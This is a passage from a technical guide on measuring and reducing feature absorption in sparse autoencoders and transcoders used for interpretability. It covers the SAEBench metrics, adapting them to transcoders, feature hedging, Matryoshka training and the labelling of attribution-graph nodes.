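Because the procedure relies on ablation, it works only up to layer 17 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word's token to the final token, where the model produces its answer. Changing the activations at the word's token in later layers has almost no effect on the answer, even if the dictionary there has absorbed the letter.

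The procedure also undercounts absorption at earlier layers. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed contribution or where the main latent still fires weakly, so it would have missed the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' own toy model.

### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* drops the ablation step and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. The test can then be used at every layer and can count both partial and shared absorption, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the contribution.

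Let $p$ be the probe's direction and $h$ the model's activation, and let latent $i$ have activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, with $p$ and $d_i$ scaled to length one. The contributions of the main latents and of the possible absorbing latents are

$$P_{\text{main}} = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad P_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

where the second sum includes only latents with a positive contribution. If the probe classifies the word correctly and $P_{\text{main}}$ is smaller than $h \cdot p$, the word's score is

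$$\frac{P_{\text{abs}}}{P_{\text{abs}} + P_{\text{main}}}$$

provided that $P_{\text{abs}}$ also makes up at least a set share of $h \cdot p$. Otherwise the score is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose that $h \cdot p$ is 10 for some word, the main latent contributes 2, and two other latents contribute 5 and 1. The score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$. The ablation procedure would give this word no weight because the main latent fired. The table compares the two methods on 1,000 S words that the probe classifies correctly, using invented counts.

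| What happens on the word | Words | Cases under the ablation method | SAEBench score per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main latent supplies the whole contribution | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| The main latent fires weakly and others supply most of it | 100 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The main latent is silent and one latent dominates | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| The main latent is silent and several latents share the work | 20 | 0 | 1 |
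| Result for the dictionary | 1,000 | 4% | 13.5% |

The same dictionary therefore gets two very different results. SAEBench also reports one minus the score, so that higher is better, and would list this dictionary at 0.865.

The absorption score also depends on the settings. The published parameters for SAEBench put no limit on the number of absorbing latents, set the minimum share to zero and accept any cosine similarity. This could inflate the score, because any latent that happens to point slightly towards the probe's direction can add to it, while latents that point slightly away do not reduce it.

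*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) used stricter settings, allowing at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and requiring them to supply at least 40% of the projection together. It also reported full absorption, the share of words on which no main latent activates and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the projection, using a cosine threshold of only 0.025. In one TopK SAE for GPT-2, the mean score was 11.6% and full absorption was 22.0%. If both measures had used the same cosine threshold, the mean would have been at least as high as full absorption, because every fully absorbed word would score 1. The stricter threshold must have excluded many absorbing latents, which is unsurprising because Chanin and colleagues found typical cosine similarities between 0.05 and 0.15.

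An absorption score is therefore useful mainly for comparing dictionaries under identical settings. Even then, the score depends on how the dictionary was trained. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak measured a mean absorption rate of 0.032 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about a third of the rate for SAEBench's own JumpReLU SAEs.

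### Adapting the test to transcoders

The SAE test uses the probe both to identify the words on which the main latent should fire and to measure what each latent writes. One direction can serve both purposes in an SAE, but a transcoder's input and output may represent the first letter along different directions. The input and output have the same number of dimensions, so code that compares decoder vectors with a probe trained on the input will run without error and return a plausible but misleading score.

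The adaptation that follows is a derivation from the SAE test, and its thresholds would need checking on real transcoders. It uses one probe trained on the MLP layer's input $x$ and another, with direction $p_{\text{out}}$, trained on the layer's output $\text{MLP}(x)$:

| Part of the test | Residual-stream SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first letter available to the dictionary? | Probe on the activations | Probe on the MLP input |
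| Which latents are the main ones? | k-sparse probing of latent activations | The same |
| What does latent $i$ contribute? | $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ | $a_i\, d_i \cdot p_{\text{out}}$ |
| How much should the latents supply together? | $h \cdot p$ | $\text{MLP}(x) \cdot p_{\text{out}}$ |

The last row matters most. Suppose the residual stream after the layer contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction, but the layer itself added only 2. The main latent supplies both units, so there is no absorption. Two other latents contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out. If the main latent's contribution is compared with the full 10 units, it seems to fall short, and SAEBench's formula gives a score of $0.5/(0.5+2) = 0.2$. Comparing it with the layer's own output of 2 gives the correct score of zero.

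If the layer writes little about first letters, the output probe will be inaccurate and there is nothing to measure. A low absorption score from such a layer is not evidence about the transcoder's quality. Dalili and Mahdavi's rule for SAEs, which excludes letters for which the probe's F1 score is 0.6 or lower, would be a sensible precaution here too. Similarly, if the input probe recognises "short" but the layer's output has no positive projection on $p_{\text{out}}$, an inactive main latent is not evidence of absorption.

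Ablation is also possible, but the threshold of 1.0 would need to change. The residual stream carries first-letter information from earlier layers past the transcoder, so removing an absorbing latent could have a much smaller effect on the model's answer, even if the latent had absorbed the layer's whole first-letter contribution.

Skip transcoders need a further correction. They add a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output, alongside the latents:

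$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b$$

If the map $W_{\text{skip}}$ writes part of the first-letter direction, the main latents need to contribute less of it. The total in the last row of the table should then be $(\text{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{skip}}\,x) \cdot p_{\text{out}}$.

For a CLT, the analyst needs a separate output probe for every layer to which the latents write. The contribution at layer $\ell'$ of a latent that reads at layer $\ell$ is

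$$a_i^{\ell}\, d_i^{\,\ell \to \ell'} \cdot p_{\text{out}}^{\ell'}, \qquad \ell \leq \ell'$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell \to \ell'}$ is here the latent's full decoder vector for that layer, not scaled to length one, because its length determines how much the latent writes there. The search for main and absorbing latents has to cover all layers up to $\ell'$. A latent can absorb a general feature's contribution at one layer and leave it alone at another, so a single average for the whole CLT could hide a badly affected layer.

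The best baseline for a per-layer transcoder is an SAE trained on the output of the same MLP layer, since both dictionaries have the same target and can use the same output probe. SAEBench already supports such SAEs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used it to measure absorption in SAEs for both MLP outputs and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, SAEBench takes about 33 minutes to set up the absorption test and 26 minutes to run it on one consumer graphics card.

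### Results for transcoders so far

The main direct evidence is still the first-letter test by Paulo and colleagues, which also covered skip transcoders. They list absorption among the improvements of transcoders, but also call the measurements noisy and describe the dictionaries as behaving similarly. The test therefore gives only weak support for choosing a transcoder over an SAE to avoid absorption.

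In the same paper, Paulo and colleagues found clearer differences between the three types on other measures. They trained dictionaries with 32, 64 or 128 active latents per token, on models with up to two billion parameters. Skip transcoders damaged the model's predictions less than the other two types and had higher automated interpretability scores at every size.

Those scores are poor evidence about absorption. In SAEBench's version of automated scoring, a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which of 14 text passages will activate it. A passage that contains "short" will almost always contain other words beginning with S, so the "starts with S" latent will fire somewhere in the passage and the prediction will be right, even if the latent doesn't fire on "short". In Dalili and Mahdavi's results for GPT-2, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries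 inside a larger one, had both the highest interpretability score (88.4%) and the most first-letter absorption (37.5%) of the three standard SAE types they trained.

SAE scores are noisy too. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained each SAE three times from different random starting points, the standard deviation of the mean first-letter score was as high as 3.5 percentage points. A difference of a few points between one transcoder and one SAE could therefore be due to chance. Results may also depend on the language model. SAEBench found substantially different absorption patterns in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, probably because smaller models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

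Later work on transcoders has mostly used metrics that don't measure absorption. Draye and colleagues evaluated their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 on explained variance (0.7 to 0.8), graph completeness (0.95) and replacement score (0.8), which is the share of influence on the output that avoids error nodes. A CLT could score well on all three despite heavy absorption, because absorption does not add to the error.

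*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose MLP outputs are sparse combinations of 8,192 known vectors. The transcoder recovered these vectors better in every configuration. In one configuration, where each output combined four vectors, the average similarity between the known vectors and their closest matches was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. Tang and colleagues' synthetic experiment found the opposite, so which type recovers features better seems to depend on the data. Neither experiment measured absorption. If the two features' outputs were orthogonal and equally long, full absorption would reduce a specific latent's similarity to its true vector from 1 to about 0.71, but many other faults would also reduce it, so an absorption rate cannot be inferred from a low recovery score.

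### Beyond first letters

The first-letter hierarchy may not be the most relevant one for an attribution graph about geography or medicine. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the SAEBench test to ten concept families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. In the weekday family, for example, "Monday" is a specific feature and "weekday" is the general one. For each family, they trained a probe to tell its members from other words in ordinary text, then looked for members on which the family's main latents fired weakly or not at all.

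They used SAEs for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, not transcoders. The table gives their results for SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, with standard deviations over three training runs:

| SAE type | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% ± 3.0 | 22.8% ± 2.1 | 52.7% ± 18.0 | 25.0% ± 14.4 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 21.4% ± 2.1 | 55.2% ± 1.4 | 29.6% ± 8.7 |
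| Matryoshka | 37.5% ± 3.5 | 35.0% ± 5.0 | 46.4% ± 3.6 | 25.2% ± 3.1 |

For the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the mean score was more than twice as high for families as for first letters, while full absorption rose only slightly. This suggests that the main latents for a family often activate weakly rather than not at all. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest mean score for first letters but the lowest for families, although the large spread for TopK makes that comparison uncertain. A spelling test alone is not enough to rank dictionaries for work on other concepts.

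Part of the higher family score may not be absorption in the strict sense. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some concepts occupy several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a ring. No single latent can represent a ring, so an SAE may spread it over several latents. The test would then count the contributions of any latents outside the main ones. This would be closer to splitting than to absorption, and a single score cannot distinguish them.

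These families also do not test the prediction that broad topics show less absorption because several of their specific features can occur at once. A word usually names only one weekday or country, just as it has only one first letter.

The first-letter test may also understate absorption in ordinary text, because SAEBench draws its words from the model's vocabulary and counts each one once, however common it is. The sparsity argument implies that absorbing a frequent word improves sparsity more than absorbing a rare one, so common words may be absorbed more often.

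An analyst studying a particular circuit can follow Dalili and Mahdavi's approach with other labels. For a graph about Dallas and Texas, a test with American cities would be more informative than one with first letters. The city test requires only a list of cities, text that mentions them and a probe that can recognise them.

### Searching without labels

Many latents represent concepts nobody has labelled in advance. The LessWrong post that gave the example of a deception latent with a gap on Mondays also describes an attempt to find absorption automatically, by looking for pairs of latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token. The latents for "starts with S" and "short" should behave like this.

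The researchers used two Gemma Scope SAEs at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They ablated latents in the earlier SAE, recorded the effects on all the latents in the later one, and compared the lists of effects by cosine similarity. They also checked about a million prompts for latents that fired together. In theory, the method can fail if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way, because the two latents may then no longer share an effect.

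The method did not work in practice. Some of the pairs it found were unrelated. Others could fire together on some words. For example, a latent that detects an initial E and one that detects pachyderms could both fire on "elephant". The method also found pairs of single-word latents that have similar effects and never fire on the same token but need not involve absorption, such as hypothetical latents for "Barack" and "Obama". The similarity scores did not fall into two groups, and the researchers found plausible cases of absorption at both ends of the range.

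Chanin and colleagues suggest looking at the weights instead, since absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ. In a transcoder this difference doesn't indicate absorption, because the two vectors belong to different spaces. Comparing latents within each space might still work. In the simple transcoder model with orthogonal features of length one, the dot product of the general and the specific latent's encoder vectors is $-\delta$, and that of their decoder vectors is $+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. An analyst could search for pairs of latents whose encoder vectors have a negative dot product and whose decoder vectors have a positive one. This derivation is untested, and related latents can show the same pattern for other reasons, so each pair would still need a test with labelled words.

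## Choosing and training a transcoder to limit absorption

Researchers can use absorption scores to choose among existing transcoders and to guide the training of new ones. Nearly all the evidence on which settings affect absorption comes from SAEs.

### Number of latents and L0

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found more absorption in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Both effects follow from the sparsity argument.

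*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example of the effect of width, from SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names like "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

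L0 also affects which mistakes are more common. At low L0, Chanin and colleagues' first-letter latents had high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the pattern reversed. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because the results varied by letter.

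In an attribution graph, low recall means missing nodes, and low precision means nodes for concepts that are absent from the prompt. An analyst can at least see a spurious node and check it against the text, so a denser transcoder is usually the safer choice, although it produces a larger graph. For a 20-token prompt and a model with 26 layers, per-layer transcoders with an L0 of 10 give about 5,200 latent nodes before pruning, while an L0 of 100 gives about 52,000.

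Reducing the number of latents makes a transcoder less accurate. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes and found that the unexplained share of variance in the MLP outputs was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of latents per layer. Halving $m$ therefore raises the unexplained share by about 12%, for example from 27% to 30%. This extra error appears in the graph's error nodes.

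### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary also distorts the latents it has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, training mixes part of the missing feature into the other feature's latent, because this lowers the reconstruction error. The paper calls this feature hedging.

Their simplest example is an SAE with only one latent. The general feature occurs on 25% of inputs, and the specific feature occurs on a fifth of those. The latent mainly learned the general direction, but its encoder and decoder both contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction. A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Without a sparsity penalty, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of

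$$\begin{pmatrix} p_{10}+p_{11} & p_{11} \\ p_{11} & p_{11} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

which contains 0.236 units of the specific direction for every unit of the general one. The mixture reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. The calculation also holds for a transcoder with one latent, if the layer's outputs for the two features are orthogonal and equally long.

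| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchical | Any correlation, including a negative one |
| Effect on the general latent | The encoder subtracts the specific feature | The encoder and decoder both include some of the specific feature |
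| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Likely effect on a graph | A missing node | A node with some misleading edges |

The last row is an inference. A hedged latent writes some of the specific feature even when only the general feature is present, so some of its outgoing edges can reflect a concept not in the prompt.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, its decoder vector should change once that feature gets its own latent. They define the hedging degree as

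$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{proj}_{\text{new}}(\Delta_i) \rVert - \lVert \text{proj}_{\text{random}}(\Delta_i) \rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of latent $i$'s decoder vector, and the projections are onto the 64 new decoder vectors and onto 64 random ones. Absorption should not affect this measure, because it changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

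In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. It declined as width increased but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. L0 had only a minor effect on hedging. Raising L0 does not appear to increase hedging, so it looks like a better way to limit absorption than reducing the number of latents.

### Activation functions and a shared sparsity budget

No common activation function prevents absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in JumpReLU SAEs, in TopK SAEs and in SAEs with an L1 penalty. The activation function does affect how many latents are usable and whether they fire as they did in training. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B, each with 32,768 latents per layer:

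| Activation function | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

By the end of training, 41% of the JumpReLU CLT's latents were dead, meaning they had stopped firing. This left only about 19,000 usable latents per layer, so the CLT's nominal width is a poor guide to how much absorption or hedging to expect.

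BatchTopK selects latents across a whole batch during training, but afterwards each latent needs a fixed threshold. Zhuo and colleagues found that these thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents, and the number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. Some latents then fail to fire on inputs that would have activated them in training, which creates gaps even without absorption. Partial absorption makes these failures more likely because the general latent already fires weakly.

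Cross-Layer TopK, the method in the last row, ranks all latents on a token together. The score of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ is its rectified preactivation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vectors:

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\,\big\lVert \big[\,w_i^{\ell \to \ell};\, \dots;\, w_i^{\ell \to L}\,\big] \big\rVert_2$$

Here $z_i^{\ell}$ is the preactivation. The 360 latents with the highest scores fire, an average of ten per layer. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that trains dead latents. Layer 16 had about 14 active latents per token, and the last layer had 0.9. Reconstruction was better than with TopK applied within each layer in the first 27 layers and worse in the last nine.

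Zhuo and colleagues did not measure absorption, but the sparsity argument implies there should be less of it in the middle layers, where more latents can fire, and more in the last layers. The ranking also makes latents with weak, general contributions less likely to fire. If "starts with S" writes an eighth as much as "short" does, its score is an eighth as high, so it may not fire even if no other latent has absorbed it.

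### Skip connections and cross-layer latents

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. The team found that skip connections reduced the error at a given L0 in both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. In graphs for one prompt, fewer latents also accounted for the same share of influence on the output when the dictionaries had skip connections.

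A skip connection could also reduce absorption. If the linear map $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns the general feature's input direction $u_1$ into its output $v_1$, it supplies the general contribution on every input, so no latent has to. A single linear map cannot do this cleanly for every feature, but training should favour common features with large outputs, and general features are at least common. However, the graph then has no node for that contribution, which passes through the skip connection and becomes part of the edges from earlier nodes to later ones.

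CLTs gave more compact graphs than per-layer transcoders in both *Circuit Tracing* and McDougall and colleagues' comparison, but neither type has been shown to be better on absorption. Per-layer transcoders are safer when the order of steps matters, because a CLT latent can skip steps that the model takes.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, targets absorption directly. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several nested prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. With prefix sizes $\mathcal{M}$, Bussmann and colleagues minimise

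$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. A small prefix has no room for thousands of specific features, so the early latents have to represent general ones.

The toy model from the absorption proof shows why this works. Suppose a small prefix contains the general latent but not the specific one. When both features are present, the prefix outputs $(1-\delta)f_1$ and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Any absorption now increases the loss. If each prefix also has an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the part of the total loss that depends on $\delta$ is

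$$p_{11}\left(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta\right)$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. For the coefficient of 0.00003 that Chanin and colleagues used in their toy experiment, this is practically zero. The protection disappears if the specific latent is in the same prefix as the general one.

On synthetic data with a tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues' standard SAE showed absorption, while their Matryoshka SAE had general latents that fired regardless of which specific features were present. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, they report significantly less absorption for the Matryoshka SAE, with slightly higher reconstruction error. In Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results for GPT-2, however, the Matryoshka SAE absorbed the most. The two groups used different models and L0s, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the GPT-2 SAE's letter and word latents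 were in the same prefix. Either way, an analyst should still test a Matryoshka dictionary for absorption.

The method also makes hedging worse, because each small prefix acts as a narrow SAE. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose adjusting the weight of each prefix's loss to balance hedging against absorption, and found that this improves the latents but eliminates neither problem. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a LessWrong post that accompanies a set of these SAEs for Gemma models, reports that in toy models absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. The post's SAEs therefore let the losses of larger prefixes influence the early latents too, which reduces hedging in those latents.

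These experiments all used SAEs. For a transcoder, the target changes from $x$ to the MLP output. In the simple transcoder model, the small prefix's squared error with both features present is

$$\lVert v_2 + \delta v_1 \rVert^2 = \lVert v_2 \rVert^2 + 2\delta\, v_1 \cdot v_2 + \delta^2 \lVert v_1 \rVert^2$$

For orthogonal outputs, the pressure against absorption is proportional to the squared length of the general contribution $v_1$. At length 0.125, this pressure is only 1/64 of what it is at length one, so Matryoshka training may do little for weak general features. If $v_2$ partly cancels $v_1$, the error is lowest at a positive $\delta$, so a gap is the right result.

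### Distilling a core of latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, look for a small set of latents that remain useful when training starts again. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with a core of latents that belongs to every prefix.
2. Score each latent in the core and the smallest prefix by $\lvert a_{u,j}\; g_u \cdot d_j \rvert$, where $a_{u,j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $u$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction and $g_u$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss. Take the 99th percentile over tokens.
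3. Choose the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score as the new core.
4. Copy and freeze the encoder vectors of these latents, reset everything else and train again.

After seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Martin-Linares and Ling used these latents in new SAEs, which outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption.

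One likely reason is that the main version applies the sparsity limit only to latents outside the core. Keeping a core latent off therefore doesn't free a slot for another latent, which removes the usual incentive to absorb its contribution. Exempting the core also raises the total L0, which could itself reduce absorption. However, a version that applied the limit to all latents showed similar overall trends, so the higher L0 is probably not the whole explanation. Freezing an encoder vector does not repair any gap it already has.

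Most of the extra compute goes to the seven training runs needed to find the core. After that, training an SAE takes the same compute as before. Automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0s. Martin-Linares and Ling tested only SAEs, but a transcoder version could use the gradient at the MLP output in the same formula.

### Anchoring latents to known features

Feature anchoring, which Tang and colleagues propose, pulls $k$ chosen latents towards known directions. It adds the following term to the loss:

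$$\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}[1{:}k,:] - U \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}[:,1{:}k] - V \rVert_F^2\right)$$

The rows of $U$ are the desired encoder vectors, the columns of $V$ are the desired decoder vectors, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. On real data, the anchors are average activations over labelled examples. For a "starts with S" latent in a transcoder, they could be the average MLP input and output on words beginning with S, each scaled to length one.

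Tang and colleagues tried anchoring on a transcoder, but only with synthetic data. With anchoring, the transcoder recovered 25.1% of the features without anchors, up from 23.6%, and a TopK SAE recovered 87.6%, up from 84.9%. The transcoder's average similarity to the true features stayed at 0.838. These results do not measure absorption.

In the simple absorption model, an anchor at exactly $u_1$ would add $\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\delta^2$ to the loss, so absorption beyond a very small $\delta$ would no longer reduce the loss. An anchor computed from average inputs is less precise. In the hedging example, the average input containing the general feature is $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$, so anchoring to it would give the latent nearly as much of the specific feature as hedging does. An anchored latent could also fail to fire because of a high JumpReLU threshold or competition in TopK. Anchoring is therefore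 most useful for a few important concepts with good labels, and the resulting latents still need an absorption test.

### What the released transcoders offer

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It includes per-layer transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes CLTs for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters). Both types come with and without skip connections.

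| Gemma Scope 2 dictionary | Layers | Number of latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | All | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Per-layer transcoders, wider choice | Four per model | 16,000, 64,000 or 256,000 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| CLTs | All, in the 270M and 1B models | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 |

McDougall and colleagues do not report absorption scores for any of these dictionaries. They explicitly mention Matryoshka training only for "our SAEs", and Google DeepMind's release announcement (2025) likewise credits the technique with helping SAEs. The transcoders probably used it too, since the paper describes a largely shared training method and sometimes uses "SAE" for the whole family. The evidence is weaker for the CLTs. Their training started from selected latents of single-layer dictionaries, but the paper does not specify whether the CLT loss itself used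 nested prefixes.

In the Matryoshka SAEs, latents with low index numbers fire much more often than later ones, so a similar pattern in a transcoder would suggest Matryoshka training. A stronger test is to reconstruct the MLP output from only the first few thousand latents and compare the error with that of random subsets of the same size.

In training Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues also penalized latents that fire often, and in the residual-stream SAEs they could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This penalty could encourage absorption, though its actual effect is unknown. General features are often common, and a general latent fires less often if it stays off wherever a specific latent can replace it, so the penalty adds to the pressure toward absorption.

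For other models, Zhuo and colleagues have released their Cross-Layer TopK CLT for Qwen3-8B, and DeepMind released an earlier set, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers who train their own CLTs with Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge can choose JumpReLU or TopK.

### Choosing among released transcoders

An analyst who cannot train a transcoder can choose one as follows:

1. Keep only sets that cover every layer, because the graph needs all of them. For the larger Gemma 3 models, this leaves 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100.
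2. Start with per-layer transcoders that have skip connections and the higher L0. Consider a CLT if the graphs are too large to read, and then check for skipped steps.
3. Test both widths on the concepts in the circuit, using labelled words and a probe on the MLP output. Prefer the width with less absorption. At four layers per model, Gemma Scope 2 includes copies of one configuration from different random starting points, which show how large a difference chance alone could produce.
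4. If the absorption scores are too close to separate, compare the precision of the main latents and the share of influence from error nodes on the actual prompts. A narrower set may have less absorption but more hedging and more error.
5. Trace the most important prompts again with the other width. If a general concept has a node in only one of the two graphs, do not conclude from the other that the model doesn't use that concept.

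## Labelling and grouping nodes whose latents have gaps

A node in an attribution graph is initially identified only by its layer, token position and index number, so an analyst has to name it before anyone can read the graph. Absorption makes the general latent's name too broad and the absorbing latent's name too narrow.

### How a node gets its label

Ameisen and colleagues label a latent mainly from the texts on which it fires. Their interface shows snippets with the strongest activations and others with weaker ones, and highlights the tokens on which the latent is active. It also lists the output tokens that the latent most promotes or suppresses directly. The easiest latents to label are early ones that fire on a particular word and late ones that promote a particular word, such as "say Austin". Latents in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers may also look at the nodes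 connected to them.

A language model can do the same job. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give GPT-5 mini five texts that activate a latent, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and ask for a label of one to five words plus a short elaboration. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, GPT-5 mini gave the label "City / city-list" to a latent that fires on New York City, Mumbai, Chicago and London, among others. Five examples can't show whether the latent fires on every city, and a five-word label leaves little room to mention exceptions.

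### When a label claims too much

Activating examples are chosen because the latent fires in them, so they can test a label's precision (whether the words that activate the latent fit the label) but not its recall (whether the latent fires on every word that fits). A word that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent appears in these examples only by chance, such as an unhighlighted "short" in a snippet chosen because the latent fired on "sun".

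Latent 6510 in the Gemma 2 2B case had an F1 score of 0.81 for words starting with S. If it fired only on S words, its recall would be $0.81/(2-0.81) \approx 0.68$, so it would miss about a third of S words even though every example of it firing supported the label.

The usual automated check also tends to miss these gaps. Patel and colleagues test a latent's description by showing a language model ten texts, five from the latent's own strongest activations and five from other latents, and asking which five belong to the latent. The descriptions scored 85.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A gap can lower this score only if one of the other latents' texts happens to highlight a word like "short".

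A better test is to list words that the label should cover, leaving out those in the examples, and check whether the latent fires on each one. If the latent misses 5% of the words, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of the missed words ($0.95^{20}$), and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. The list should always include the words in the traced prompts, because a gap there affects the graph directly.

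Low recall can come from feature splitting as well as absorption. If the missed words have something obvious in common, such as a capital letter, splitting is more likely and the latent needs a narrower label. Until the cause is clear, a label with the exception noted, such as "starts with S (misses 'short')", is safer than a general one.

### When a label claims too little

The absorbing latent passes the same test. It fires on "short" and almost nothing else, so the label "short" describes when it fires with high precision and recall. But the label omits part of what the latent writes.

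The list of promoted tokens may not reveal the omission, especially for early latents, which often act through attention and later layers. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the model's score for the correct next token. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction. Such an effect has to travel through attention, so a list of directly promoted tokens leaves it out.

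People may also be worse than language models at describing how neurons affect the output. Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions of eight groups of neurons with the best of 20 attempts by a language model. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the group's measured behaviour. For the inputs that activate a group, the expert and the language model scored about the same, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For the effect on the output, the expert scored 0.65 and the language model 0.81.

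The decoder vector gives a more direct check. As in the absorption test for transcoders, the analyst computes the latent's contribution along the output probe's direction, $a_i\, d_i \cdot p_{\text{out}}$, and compares it with the general latent's contribution on a word where the general latent fires. Ranking latents by their similarity to the probe is not enough, because the "short" latent is only weakly aligned with the probe and compensates by firing strongly.

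The analyst can also check the label against the graph's edges. If the "short" node has strong edges to nodes that promote the letter S, the word's meaning is unlikely to explain them. The analyst can remove the $p_{\text{out}}$ direction from the decoder vector and recompute the edges, much as Chanin and colleagues did when they ablated the "short" latent. If any edges disappear, they depended on the first letter, and the label should mention it, as in "short, and starts with S".

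### What the addition study found about labels

In arithmetic, a researcher can check a latent's label against every case. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each latent's activity at the equals sign on a grid. The grid shows exactly which of these prompts make the latent fire there.

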